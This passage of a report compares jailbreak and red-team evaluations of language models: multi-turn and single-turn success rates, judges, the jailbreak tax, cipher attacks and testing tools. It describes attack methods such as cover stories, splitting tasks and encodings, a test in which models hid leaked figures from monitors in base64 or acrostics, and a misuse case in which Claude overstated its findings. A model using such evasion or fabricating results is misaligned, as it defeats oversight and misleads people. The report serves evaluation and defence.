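The single-turn figures for Amazon's Nova models are each model's multi-turn rate minus the difference Conley and Chang report between the two rates. The six models missing from the table (four Claude models and the Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5.4) had multi-turn rates of 12.18% to 16.20%.

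Some of these differences could be due to chance. With 466 attacks per model, the 95% margin of error on the multi-turn rate is about four percentage points for GPT-5.4 and three for Claude Opus 4.5. The true margins are probably wider, because attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, but the difference is too small to conclude that it resists these attacks better than Opus 4.5. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 is well outside the margins.

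Grok 4.1 Fast appears twice because xAI offers it with reasoning on or off. Turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47% in an otherwise identical test. Someone using an app built on Grok may not be able to tell which setting its developer chose. This result covers only one model, and In and colleagues found that reasoning doesn't always help.

Attack success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Averaged over all 15 models, success rates ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role-play. For each strategy, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79.51 percentage points apart. Grok without reasoning did badly against all five strategies, so training it to resist one of them would probably not have been enough to protect it.

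### What the rankings mean for choosing a model

The single-turn rates alone would give the bookshop's owner little reason to choose Claude Opus 4.5 over GPT-5.4 for the chatbot. The rates are 2.19% and 2.74%, each with a margin of error of over half a percentage point. In the multi-turn test, however, attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Opus 4.5. The single-turn rates of Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning are even closer, at 34.05% and 34.15%, but Nova had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest.

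However, the owner shouldn't simply switch to the multi-turn ranking, where Nova 2 Lite comes first. A customer who wants the murderer's name can send a single message, and an attacker will use whichever kind of attack works better. When each model is judged by the higher of its single-turn and multi-turn rates, Nova 2 Lite (34.05%) looks weaker than GPT-5.4 (24.68%), and Opus 4.5 (11.16%) looks stronger than both.

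The right ranking also depends on the product. A chatbot that keeps conversation history is open to both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. For a tool that only labels customer reviews as positive or negative, one at a time, the single-turn rate is more relevant, although someone who can submit many reviews still gets many attempts.

Neither rate measures how a model treats innocent customers. Conley and Chang sent only attacks, so a model that refused to continue any long conversation would have scored well. They also recorded only pass or fail, which doesn't distinguish a model that refused an attack from one that didn't understand it. Misunderstanding could explain part of the Nova results, but Conley and Chang didn't check for it.

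### Whether the two tests used the same requests

Conley and Chang call their evaluation "paired", which could mean that they used the same harmful requests in both the single-turn and multi-turn tests. They never say so, and the results suggest that they didn't. The content types with the highest success rates in the single-turn test were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. In the multi-turn test, they included murder, branded content and prompt extraction (getting a model to reveal its instructions), although the two sets of labels could overlap.

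The Nova results are stronger evidence. A multi-turn attacker can open with any message from the single-turn test and carry on only if it fails. If both tests had the same requests, opening messages and standard of success, then

P(success within t turns) ≥ P(success on the first turn)

and the multi-turn rate could be lower only by chance. Nova Lite's was lower by 34.74 percentage points. The tests must therefore differ in something besides the number of turns, such as the requests, their wording or the scoring. Whatever lowered the multi-turn rates for Nova could have raised them for other models.

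Extra attempts could also produce a gap as large as GPT-5.4's. If each try independently had the single-turn success rate of 2.74%, ten tries would succeed at least once 24.3% of the time (1 − 0.9726¹⁰), almost the same as the multi-turn rate of 24.68%. By the same calculation, matching the multi-turn rate would take five or six tries for Claude Opus 4.5 and six or seven for Gemini 3 Pro.

This calculation only illustrates that a ninefold rise needn't mean the conversation itself weakened the model. Real tries are neither equal nor independent, and Conley and Chang's description of their method gives no limit on turns or retries, so readers can't work out how many chances the attacker had. They describe their study as comparative, not causal.

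### Cisco's interest, prompts and scoring

Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), its earlier study of open-weight models, urges organisations to consider "advanced AI security solutions", including guardrails that account for the conversation. Cisco ran that study with its own assessment tool, AI Defense, according to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025). This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Conley and Chang prominently reported the Nova results, which complicate the case against single-turn tests.

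Conley and Chang's wording is sometimes stronger than their data. Their subtitle says that closed models "collapse" under repeated pressure, which fits Gemini 3 Pro and Grok without reasoning better than the eight models with multi-turn attack success rates below 17%. Cybersecurity Dive quotes them as saying that the pattern from open models "holds in closed ones". Multi-turn attacks on the open models succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones, but single-turn attacks succeeded more often on the three Nova models, which are closed.

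Cisco's team chose the prompts partly for their high success rates and included difficult ones on violence and self-harm. The reported rates therefore don't show how often these models comply with harmful requests in ordinary use, as Conley and Chang acknowledge. The selection could also distort the ranking. If the team picked prompts that had worked on one company's models, those models would look worse than they are. The report doesn't say which models' results guided the choice.

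A successful attack can also be fairly trivial, since the tests cover profanity as well as murder. Results for individual topics don't reliably show how serious a model's failures are, because most categories in the multi-turn test had five attacks per model. One success changes a model's rate in such a category by 20 percentage points.

The tests ran the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would normally have. Amy Chang, one of the two authors, told Help Net Security that such guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. A buyer needs to know how much they reduce it. If some products had filters as effective as Sharma and colleagues' classifiers and others had none, the ranking could change again.

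Conley and Chang used the outcome labels already in Cisco's data without judging the replies again. They don't report how often the judges agreed or how much of the judging was done by people. MT-JailBench showed that the choice of judge can change success rates a great deal. Within one test, a lenient judge probably inflates every model's score, so it distorts the ranking less than it would distort a comparison between two tests that may have had different judges.

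### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since Cisco's study. Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes two jailbreak tests, which OpenAI ran without the classifiers that protect the model in production.

One test uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by other models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, to check whether Astra could also resist unfamiliar attackers. Astra refused most of the prompts, more than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI says the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

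The fixed prompts favour Astra because the attackers designed them to defeat its predecessors. Jain and colleagues found that stored attacks tend to work less well on models they weren't designed for, so Astra could have outscored the older models on this set without being more robust in general. OpenAI says the older models' lower scores are expected for this reason.

The other test is multi-turn and uses adaptive attackers, again different from those used in training. OpenAI reports the result for different attempt budgets. With a budget of n attacks, the model's score is

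D(n) = P(none of the n attacks obtains unsafe assistance)

so a single success counts as a defeat for the model, however many attacks it resisted. A graph of D(n) shows how quickly a model's resistance wears down as the attacker persists, which Cisco's single percentage can't show. OpenAI plots these scores in a chart and says that Astra improved on earlier models. Its description of the test doesn't give the number of turns or the attackers' instructions, so outsiders would struggle to repeat it. It also doesn't say whether the fixed and multi-turn tests share any requests, which leaves the effect of conversation as unclear as in Cisco's study.

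The card also covers conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals a harmful intention. OpenAI also tried these with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Astra did significantly better than earlier models. A safeguard like this might also detect one customer collecting clues about the murderer over several chats. It would help less against Sun and colleagues' attackers, who spread their questions across accounts that nobody can link.

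OpenAI also ran simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which an adversarial user responds to the model's replies. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. This can make a failure look small, because a conversation with one harmful reply out of twenty still scores 95%.

Newer models aren't always harder to jailbreak. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) as saying that OpenAI had changed when both models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

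In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, found that an early version of the model with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. With the production safeguards on, every version refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Testing only the product would have missed the weakness, but results from the model alone would have exaggerated what a user could obtain.

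OpenAI still runs multi-turn tests. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two other models, lists a multi-turn jailbreak test but not a fixed one.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude

Anthropic already reported single-turn and multi-turn tests in separate sections of its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models that Cisco tested. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that it updated its multi-turn tests to reflect new kinds of attack, and that the model's overall performance was comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

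Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 describes the model's multi-turn behaviour as similar to that of Opus 4.8, although some replies were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. On a new set of conversations about election integrity, Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8.

Comparing a model with an earlier one can reveal a decline, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. Cisco measured a multi-turn attack success rate of 13.36% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 comparable, but it used different tests, so Cisco wouldn't necessarily measure about 13% for Sonnet 5.

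Anthropic also found that safety instructions in the claude.ai app's system prompt helped Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt, in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. If the same was true of the older Claude models, an attacker using the app would have succeeded less often than Cisco's rates for those models suggest.

These findings don't necessarily apply to the later Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance fall from one release to the next, so developers have to rerun the tests for every new model.

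Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic, in a paper published on 13 November 2026, also argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. The paper calls for tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

### Results from outside testers

FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives its results for the safeguards of four models tested under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI's testers found no reliable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though one may exist. A single cost figure can account for retries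 and long conversations, which is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show which kind of attack worked.

Models from xAI and Google also had the two highest multi-turn rates in Cisco's tests. FAR.AI tested newer versions by a different method, so the agreement is some evidence that the broad differences Cisco found between companies weren't just a result of its choice of prompts.

The security company Gray Swan tests far more models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models, tested with both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. The headline figure is the chance that a model's safeguards fail within one attempt. For chemical weapons, this was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The figure combines single-turn and multi-turn results, so it can't show whether failure rates differ between them.

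A single attempt is also a limited test, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weakened under sustained pressure. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the items. The difference between these rates and Cisco's 24.68% for GPT-5.4 isn't evidence of progress, because Cisco's test included much milder requests and left out deployed safeguards.

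Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that also measures how often models answer harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything can't get the top score. One of the index's five parts tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques, and the company plans to add more sophisticated ones. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models itself without safety classifiers, to imitate what a motivated attacker could do with each. Cisco and Gray Swan are among the companies that supported the project.

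In the Astra card, OpenAI includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute in the chapters on alignment and monitorability. Those chapters cover whether the model misbehaves on its own initiative and whether overseers can detect it, not whether a user can jailbreak it. iAfrica reports that most public data on model safety still comes from the developers' own tests.

### Encodings and long inputs

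None of these results includes a separate success rate for base64, homoglyphs or long inputs filled with examples. Cisco's single-turn prompts include a group labelled "obfuscation". The two most successful groups were attempts to override the model's instructions (23.68%) and "token exploitation" (22.58%), so obfuscation had a lower average than both. Conley and Chang don't say which encodings they used, and they would have counted a model as resisting a disguised prompt even if it had only misread it.

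OpenAI's description of its jailbreak tests for Astra doesn't mention encodings or long inputs either. The attackers in those tests may have used them, but a combined score wouldn't show whether those methods worked.

The OpenAI card does contain an indirect clue, from a test of how well monitors detect misbehaviour. The models had to secretly leak confidential figures while working on another task. Astra usually hid the figures in comments in a web page's code, written in base64 or hexadecimal (a way of writing data with sixteen symbols). GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods, such as acrostics. A monitor that saw only the models' actions caught Astra more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

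Unless Astra used a program to do the encoding, it can write base64 and presumably read it too. If so, a low success rate for base64 attacks on Astra would have to come from its safety training or from filters, whereas Maddula's small models were protected because they couldn't read the request.

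## What a missed attack gives the attacker

When a red-team suite misses an attack, the developer believes the model is safer than it is. How much that matters depends on what an attacker can do with the model's reply.

Suppose a customer gets past the bookshop chatbot's training and it replies "the gardener". The chatbot has complied, but its answer may be a guess, and it is useful only if the gardener did it. Even a correct answer does little damage if the ending is already in a dozen online reviews. To judge a missed attack, a developer needs to know whether the model complied, whether its answer was correct and useful, and whether the answer enabled harm that would otherwise have been difficult.

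An ASR usually measures only whether the model complied. HarmBench's judge, for example, doesn't require the content to be correct, and a judge given only the request and the reply has no information about what the attacker could have found elsewhere.

### Empty jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks stop a model from refusing but get nothing useful out of it. One paper reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* describes an attempt to reproduce that result, in which most of the replies were vacuous or incoherent.

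The team's judge first decides whether the model refused. It then rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero, and the bookshop chatbot would also score close to zero if it agreed to reveal the murderer but then talked about the weather instead.

Five people rated 1,361 replies on the same scale. Searching for refusal phrases overestimated their ratings by an average of 0.484, almost half the scale. StrongREJECT's judge overestimated them by an average of 0.012 and HarmBench's by 0.013. A suite that uses HarmBench's judge should therefore exclude most empty replies.

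The team suspected that jailbreaks also make models less capable, and tested 37 jailbreaks in two ways. One test used Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The other gave GPT-4o harmless multiple-choice questions. Refusals could not explain differences between jailbreaks in either test. In both, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to produce worse answers.

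This was only a tendency, and two methods that use a second model to rewrite the request, PAIR and a persuasion-based attack, often got high-quality answers. When the team chose the best of all the jailbreaks for each request, the average score was between 0.95 and 0.99 on three models with safety training. Taking the highest of many scores also favors answers the judge overrated, so the true average is probably lower. But an attacker who can try dozens of methods cares more about the best reply than the average one.

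The measured success rate of translated requests still depends heavily on how replies are scored. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 requests into four languages, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and tried them on three open models. The attack success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a judge followed StrongREJECT's instructions. They reviewed 50 replies from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

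A third judge, a fine-tuned classifier, put the ASR for translation at 62.7%. But it was stricter than the StrongREJECT-style judge on persuasive rewording, giving 6.7% compared with 52.7%. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for these replies, so they can't say which judge was more accurate.

### The jailbreak tax

StrongREJECT rates how convincing an answer is, not whether it is true. Checking the truth of a harmful answer can take an expert, and testing a weapon design would be dangerous. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

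The bookshop's owner could do the same by instructing the chatbot not to discuss prices, then using a jailbreak to ask what three £8 paperbacks cost. If the chatbot answers £27 instead of £24, the jailbreak has worked but the answer is wrong.

Let B be the share of questions that the original model answers correctly, and J the share of correct answers among those it gives when jailbroken. The jailbreak tax is the proportion of accuracy lost:

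tax = (B − J) / B

Nikolić and colleagues instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, then tried eight kinds of attack. The 70-billion-parameter model originally got 93.9% of a set of school maths problems right. PAIR reduced that accuracy by up to 91%, leaving at worst fewer than one answer in ten correct. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced it very little. A direct instruction to ignore the ban also reduced it very little, so the loss came from the attacks and not from teaching the model to refuse.

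PAIR's rewording of a question can distract the model or leave out information needed to answer it. The team also tried telling the attacker model to change only the text around the original question.

Success rates did not predict the tax, so ranking attacks by ASR can put the worse one first. For example, consider two hypothetical attacks on a model that normally gets 94% of answers right. The first gets a reply 99% of the time but has a tax of 90%, so it produces a correct answer to about 9% of questions. The second gets a reply only 40% of the time but has no tax, so it produces a correct answer to about 38%.

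Training a model to refuse arithmetic is artificial. In a more realistic test, the team reworded maths problems to mention harmful subjects, which triggered Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training. The PAIR and TAP attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with problems reworded to mention harmless subjects such as unicorns. Because both sets were reworded, strange wording alone shouldn't account for the drop.

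For most attacks, the jailbreak tax was about as high on the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as on the 8-billion-parameter version. On this evidence, a developer might have hoped that larger models would also be poor assistants when jailbroken.

### Smaller losses in frontier models

That hope looks much weaker after a study by four Anthropic researchers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran Opus 4.6 a second time at maximum reasoning effort. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers. Most of the 28 came from professional red teams or from Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, so they are closer to what a skilled attacker would use than a list drawn only from academic papers.

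The team used harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, mainly in biology. The questions ranged from recalling facts to planning a cloning procedure, which copies and combines pieces of DNA. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the model to work through the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

The table gives accuracy in percent on three of the benchmarks, first without a jailbreak and then averaged over all 28 jailbreaks. The last column gives the average share of accuracy lost across all five benchmarks. The losses for the middle four models are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

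| Model | Biosecurity facts: plain / jailbroken | Graduate-level science: plain / jailbroken | Cloning problems: plain / jailbroken | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2 / 55.1 | 64.6 / 39.1 | 57.6 / 39.7 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 85.5 / 73.8 | 70.2 / 51.4 | 63.6 / 44.7 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 / 77.8 | 74.2 / 56.6 | 66.7 / 48.4 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5 / 82.4 | 83.3 / 68.5 | 75.8 / 62.7 | 11.8% |
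| Opus 4.6 | 88.7 / 83.5 | 85.9 / 70.9 | 75.8 / 62.7 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 89.9 / 87.8 | 92.4 / 87.3 | 97.0 / 73.2 | 7.7% |

Most of the accuracy Opus 4.6 still lost at maximum reasoning was on the cloning problems. On the other four benchmarks, it lost an average of about 3.5% of its accuracy. Even when jailbroken, it did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

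Ciphers explain much of the trend, since Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. The stronger models lost almost no performance on Base64, Morse code and leetspeak, and largely avoided the comprehension failures that protect small models. A few elaborate ciphers remained difficult for every model.

The multiple-choice format probably understates the damage to weaker models' accuracy. The four options were in plain text, so a model that couldn't read the question could still guess, and random guessing gets 25% right. Correcting for guesses widens the gap between the models. On the biosecurity questions, Haiku 4.5 lost 33% of its accuracy but 47% of its advantage over guessing, while both figures were under 4% for Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning.

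But attackers rarely need to answer multiple-choice questions. Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in which an agent carried out 30 open-ended biology tasks. The agent used a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without refusing. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average. The loss was 1.7% for ROT13 and 60.7% for Morse code.

Left to itself, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could read. Even when the team pushed it to keep using the cipher, it lapsed into plain text in roughly a quarter to three-quarters of its turns. The 40% figure is therefore rough. The loss might be smaller with a better-designed attack, or larger if the agent stayed in cipher throughout. The same problem may affect the multiple-choice results, since only six of the 19 ciphers in the paper's catalogue also disguise the reply.

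An attack must also get past the provider's filters. The team tried the jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology questions on the three models that Anthropic protects with classifiers. The classifiers blocked most of the jailbreaks nearly every time, and one elaborate cipher that often got through lowered the model's accuracy by about a third. The exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that makes the classifiers miss the question after it. It got 92% to 100% of the exchanges past the classifiers and lowered accuracy by less than 5%.

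The filter test used harmful questions but did not check the answers, so an exchange in which the model refused or answered with nonsense might also have passed the filter. The accuracy test used harmless questions with known answers. The results make it likely that the attack can obtain accurate answers to harmful questions, but they don't measure how often it does.

Zhu and colleagues' findings show that a more capable model doesn't necessarily have the same tax, but not that Nikolić and colleagues measured it wrongly. The later study used fixed templates, covered only one company's models, and left out PAIR and TAP, which had caused the largest losses in the earlier one. The earlier study had also already found attacks with almost no tax. A developer should therefore measure the loss for each combination of model, attack and task, and shouldn't rely on a loss in a safety case, the argument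 that a model is safe enough to release.

### Checking whether an answer would work

A harmless test can show how a jailbreak affects accuracy in general, but not whether a particular harmful reply is correct. Several recent judges are designed to assess those replies directly.

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) looks for errors in both the steps and their order. Suppose instructions for repairing a loose book cover say to clamp the book shut, leave it overnight and then apply the glue. Each step belongs in the repair, but following them in that order would not fix the book.

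The SEAV method first divides a reply into steps. A language model searches the web for evidence on each step and works out which steps depend on others. It receives the steps in shuffled order when working out these dependencies, so that it can't rely on the original order being right. Finally, SEAV scores how far someone could get by following the instructions.

The team tested SEAV on 154 replies in which models gave deliberately inaccurate answers instead of refusing. SEAV counted 42.2% as successful jailbreaks, an ordinary judge model 57.8%, and StrongREJECT 95.5%. A judge that rewards convincing detail can easily mistake a convincing falsehood for a successful attack. SEAV's rate is still high, but nobody independently checked that every reply was wrong, so some of its positive verdicts may be correct.

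To test sensitivity to order, Wu and colleagues rearranged 137 sets of everyday instructions from wikiHow. When the new order broke a dependency between steps, SEAV's verdict changed from success in 61.0% of cases, compared with 1.5% for StrongREJECT. SEAV's verdict also changed in 9.6% of cases where the new order was still valid.

They then applied SEAV to samples of replies that four existing datasets had labelled as successes. It rejected 51.0%, 34.7% and 22.1% of the replies from three datasets and none from the fourth. Each sample had only 49 to 77 replies, and the rejections are disagreements between judges, not confirmed errors. Still, the results suggest that some published success rates include many answers that wouldn't work.

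Jailbroken replies often contain role-play, disclaimers and other material that can mislead a judge. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extracts the passages that address the original request and judges only those. It agreed with human labels on 97.27% of 330 replies, none of which contained an obvious refusal. The labels recorded whether an answer was complete, clear and on topic, but not whether it was true.

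A judge can be good at recognising full answers but bad at recognising false ones, which may explain why StrongREJECT looks poor in Wu and colleagues' test of deliberate errors but good in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which includes the JailMeter replies. That paper also found that replies without a refusal are much harder to classify.

Correctness isn't the right standard for every request. Wu and colleagues point out that a model should refuse some requests outright, such as those for chemical weapons, and that even a wrong answer to one of these is a failure of its safety training. SEAV can also pass instructions that are accurate but too vague to follow. It evaluates one reply at a time, so it can't detect when an attacker could combine several harmless-looking answers into something that works.

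### Tasks split and disguised in a real attack

Misuse of deployed models gives some evidence of which methods attackers choose. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case. In September 2025, the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

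The attackers' software divided each operation into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked legitimate in isolation. It assigned these tasks to separate Claude agents and collected the results across sessions. The attackers also falsely told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing.

A suite of plainly harmful requests would be a poor test for this campaign, because security professionals ask for network scans every day. The sustained activity eventually exposed the attackers.

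The campaign also shows that a compliant model isn't always useful. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. But the model often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. This resembles a jailbreak tax, but the same model may well make similar mistakes in legitimate security work, and there is no comparison between the two.

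It is harder to say how much the attackers gained. They were well resourced and relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, so they could presumably have carried out some of these intrusions without Claude. The clearest gains were in speed and labour, since the agents sent several requests a second and worked on many targets at once.

A less skilled attacker may gain more from a missed attack than a skilled one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic claimed in September 2026 that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. The ransomware case is consistent with that claim, but a single case can't establish it for hackers in general.

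### Encoded instructions in practice

Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 mentions no encoded prompts. The attackers may not have needed any, since using a cover story and dividing the tasks were enough to get Claude's help. But the account doesn't reproduce the full prompts, so the omission is weak evidence that the attackers never used encoding.

Skilled testers try encodings against deployed models, even well-defended ones. Of the 19 ciphers that Zhu and colleagues tested, 11 came from Anthropic's bug bounty and three from red-team organisations. Some combined an unusual alphabet with a fictional character or a puzzle for the model to solve. But testers are rewarded for getting past a filter, whereas a criminal also needs a reliable answer and may prefer a simple lie about why they are asking.

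### What misuse records leave out

Published cases are a poor guide to how common each method is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud to biological misuse. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO quotes Anthropic as saying that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found.

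A larger set avoids some of this selection. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, 67.3% of them had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware. The figure does not show whether they needed a jailbreak to do so.

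The set also contains only people whom Anthropic caught, through automated safeguards or its own investigations, so methods that evade detection would look rarer than they are. Suppose 100 attackers use ciphers and 100 split their requests, and the provider detects 90% of the first group but only 20% of the second. Its records would contain 90 cipher attacks and 20 split ones, although the two methods were equally common. Attackers who run an open model on their own computers do not appear in a provider's records.

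A provider also cannot tell from its misuse records what an attacker would have achieved without the model, because everyone in those records used it. The ransomware seller might have copied existing code, hired a programmer or given up. Researchers could estimate the difference the model makes by giving similar people a harmless version of the task, some with the model and some with only a search engine.

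## Designing a suite that covers these attacks

The bookshop's owner can start with free tools that already offer encoded prompts, scripted conversations and adaptive attackers. However, a tool's default run may use only some of its features, and standard attack sets rarely include matching harmless requests.

### What existing suites and tools cover

garak is an open-source scanner maintained by NVIDIA. It consists of probes, which each carry out one kind of attack, and detectors, which score the replies. PyRIT is Microsoft's toolkit for building red-team tests. Its converters transform a prompt before sending it, and its multi-turn attacks include Crescendo.

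The other three are closer to finished test sets. SORRY-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Xie, Qi and colleagues, rewrites single-turn harmful requests in other styles, languages and ciphers. MultiBreak, by Song and colleagues, has 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six messages, covering 2,665 distinct harmful goals. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) runs three adaptive attacks (Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming) through one program, which can also give the target model simulated tools.

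| Suite or tool | Fixed conversations | Adaptive attacker | Encodings | Encodings combined with other attacks | Matched harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | No | Yes, mostly off by default | Yes | Optional, off by default | No |
| PyRIT | If the user supplies them | Yes | Yes | If the user sets them up | Not in its encoding test |
| SORRY-Bench | No | No | Some ciphers | No | No |
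| MultiBreak | Yes | No | Not tested separately | No | No |
| AJAR | No | Yes | No | No | No |

A "yes" under encodings can be misleading. Most of garak's encoding probes send an encoded string and try to get the model to decode and repeat it, and the detector checks whether the decoded string appears in the reply. If the owner used "the gardener" as the string, the chatbot would fail for repeating those words, even though the customer had supplied them and the chatbot had revealed nothing. A chatbot that followed an encoded request without repeating it could pass.

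These probes are still useful for checking which encodings a model can read and whether a filter catches the decoded text, but they don't measure whether the model complies with encoded requests. The latest garak documentation lists probes that score whether the model acts on an encoded instruction, but they are off by default and don't appear in the documentation for the stable release.

PyRIT's encoding test imitates garak's. By default, it encodes slurs and snippets of malicious web code, and scores whether the model decodes and repeats them. If a model does well on both tests, the second result adds little, because both mostly measure the same thing.

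### What a default run leaves out

garak's *Getting Started* says that a scan runs all the probes by default. In practice it runs those marked as active, as garak's configuration guide explains. The probe for gradual escalation, which can make up to ten calls per conversation, is inactive.

Garak's GOAT probe, in which an attacker model reads each reply and picks a technique for its next message, is also off by default. If a user switches it on and leaves its other settings unchanged, it tries five harmful goals with up to five messages each. Even if all five attacks failed, that would be little evidence about the target, because the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 45%, by the exact calculation that the rule of three approximates.

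The number of requests in a test run is a poor guide to which attacks it covers. According to NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*, the default run of Auditor, NVIDIA's testing service built on garak, makes about 79,070 requests, up from about 29,000 in an earlier version. The run includes 15 of the 20 encoding probes, but not leetspeak or the escalation probe. One of its probes automatically generates attacks to elicit toxic language. For the search methods GCG, TAP and AutoDAN, it uses stored attacks instead of running live searches.

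In garak, users can combine attacks by turning on a buff, which rewrites the prompts from other probes, for example by converting them to base64. By default, garak then sends only the rewritten prompts, so a user who wants to know how much the encoding changed the result must also set garak to keep the originals. PyRIT's encoding test includes an unencoded baseline unless the user removes it.

### Replaying a conversation or running an attacker

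Replaying a recorded conversation against each new version of the bookshop chatbot takes little effort and gives every version the same test. But as with the replayed Crescendo attacks, later messages may refer to replies that the new version never gave. If the attack then fails, the new version may be safer, or the recording may no longer fit the chatbot's replies.

To check how well their scripts fit the target's replies, Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate each conversation for natural flow and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT-4.1-mini as the target, the scripts scored 0.947 and ActorAttack, which writes its messages during the conversation, scored 0.879. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, the scripts scored 0.706 and ActorAttack 0.756. Song and colleagues also observed that Llama tends to give short refusals that end the discussion, so a script's next message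 would have nothing to follow.

Scripts can still be strong attacks. With one attempt per goal and Llama Guard as the judge, MultiBreak's scripts succeeded 71.0% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 49.9% for X-Teaming and 38.0% for ActorAttack. The comparison favours the scripts, because Song and colleagues had already tried them on several open models, rewritten some of the inconsistent ones and kept those that usually worked. The one-attempt limit also removed much of the advantage of X-Teaming and ActorAttack, which normally get several attempts.

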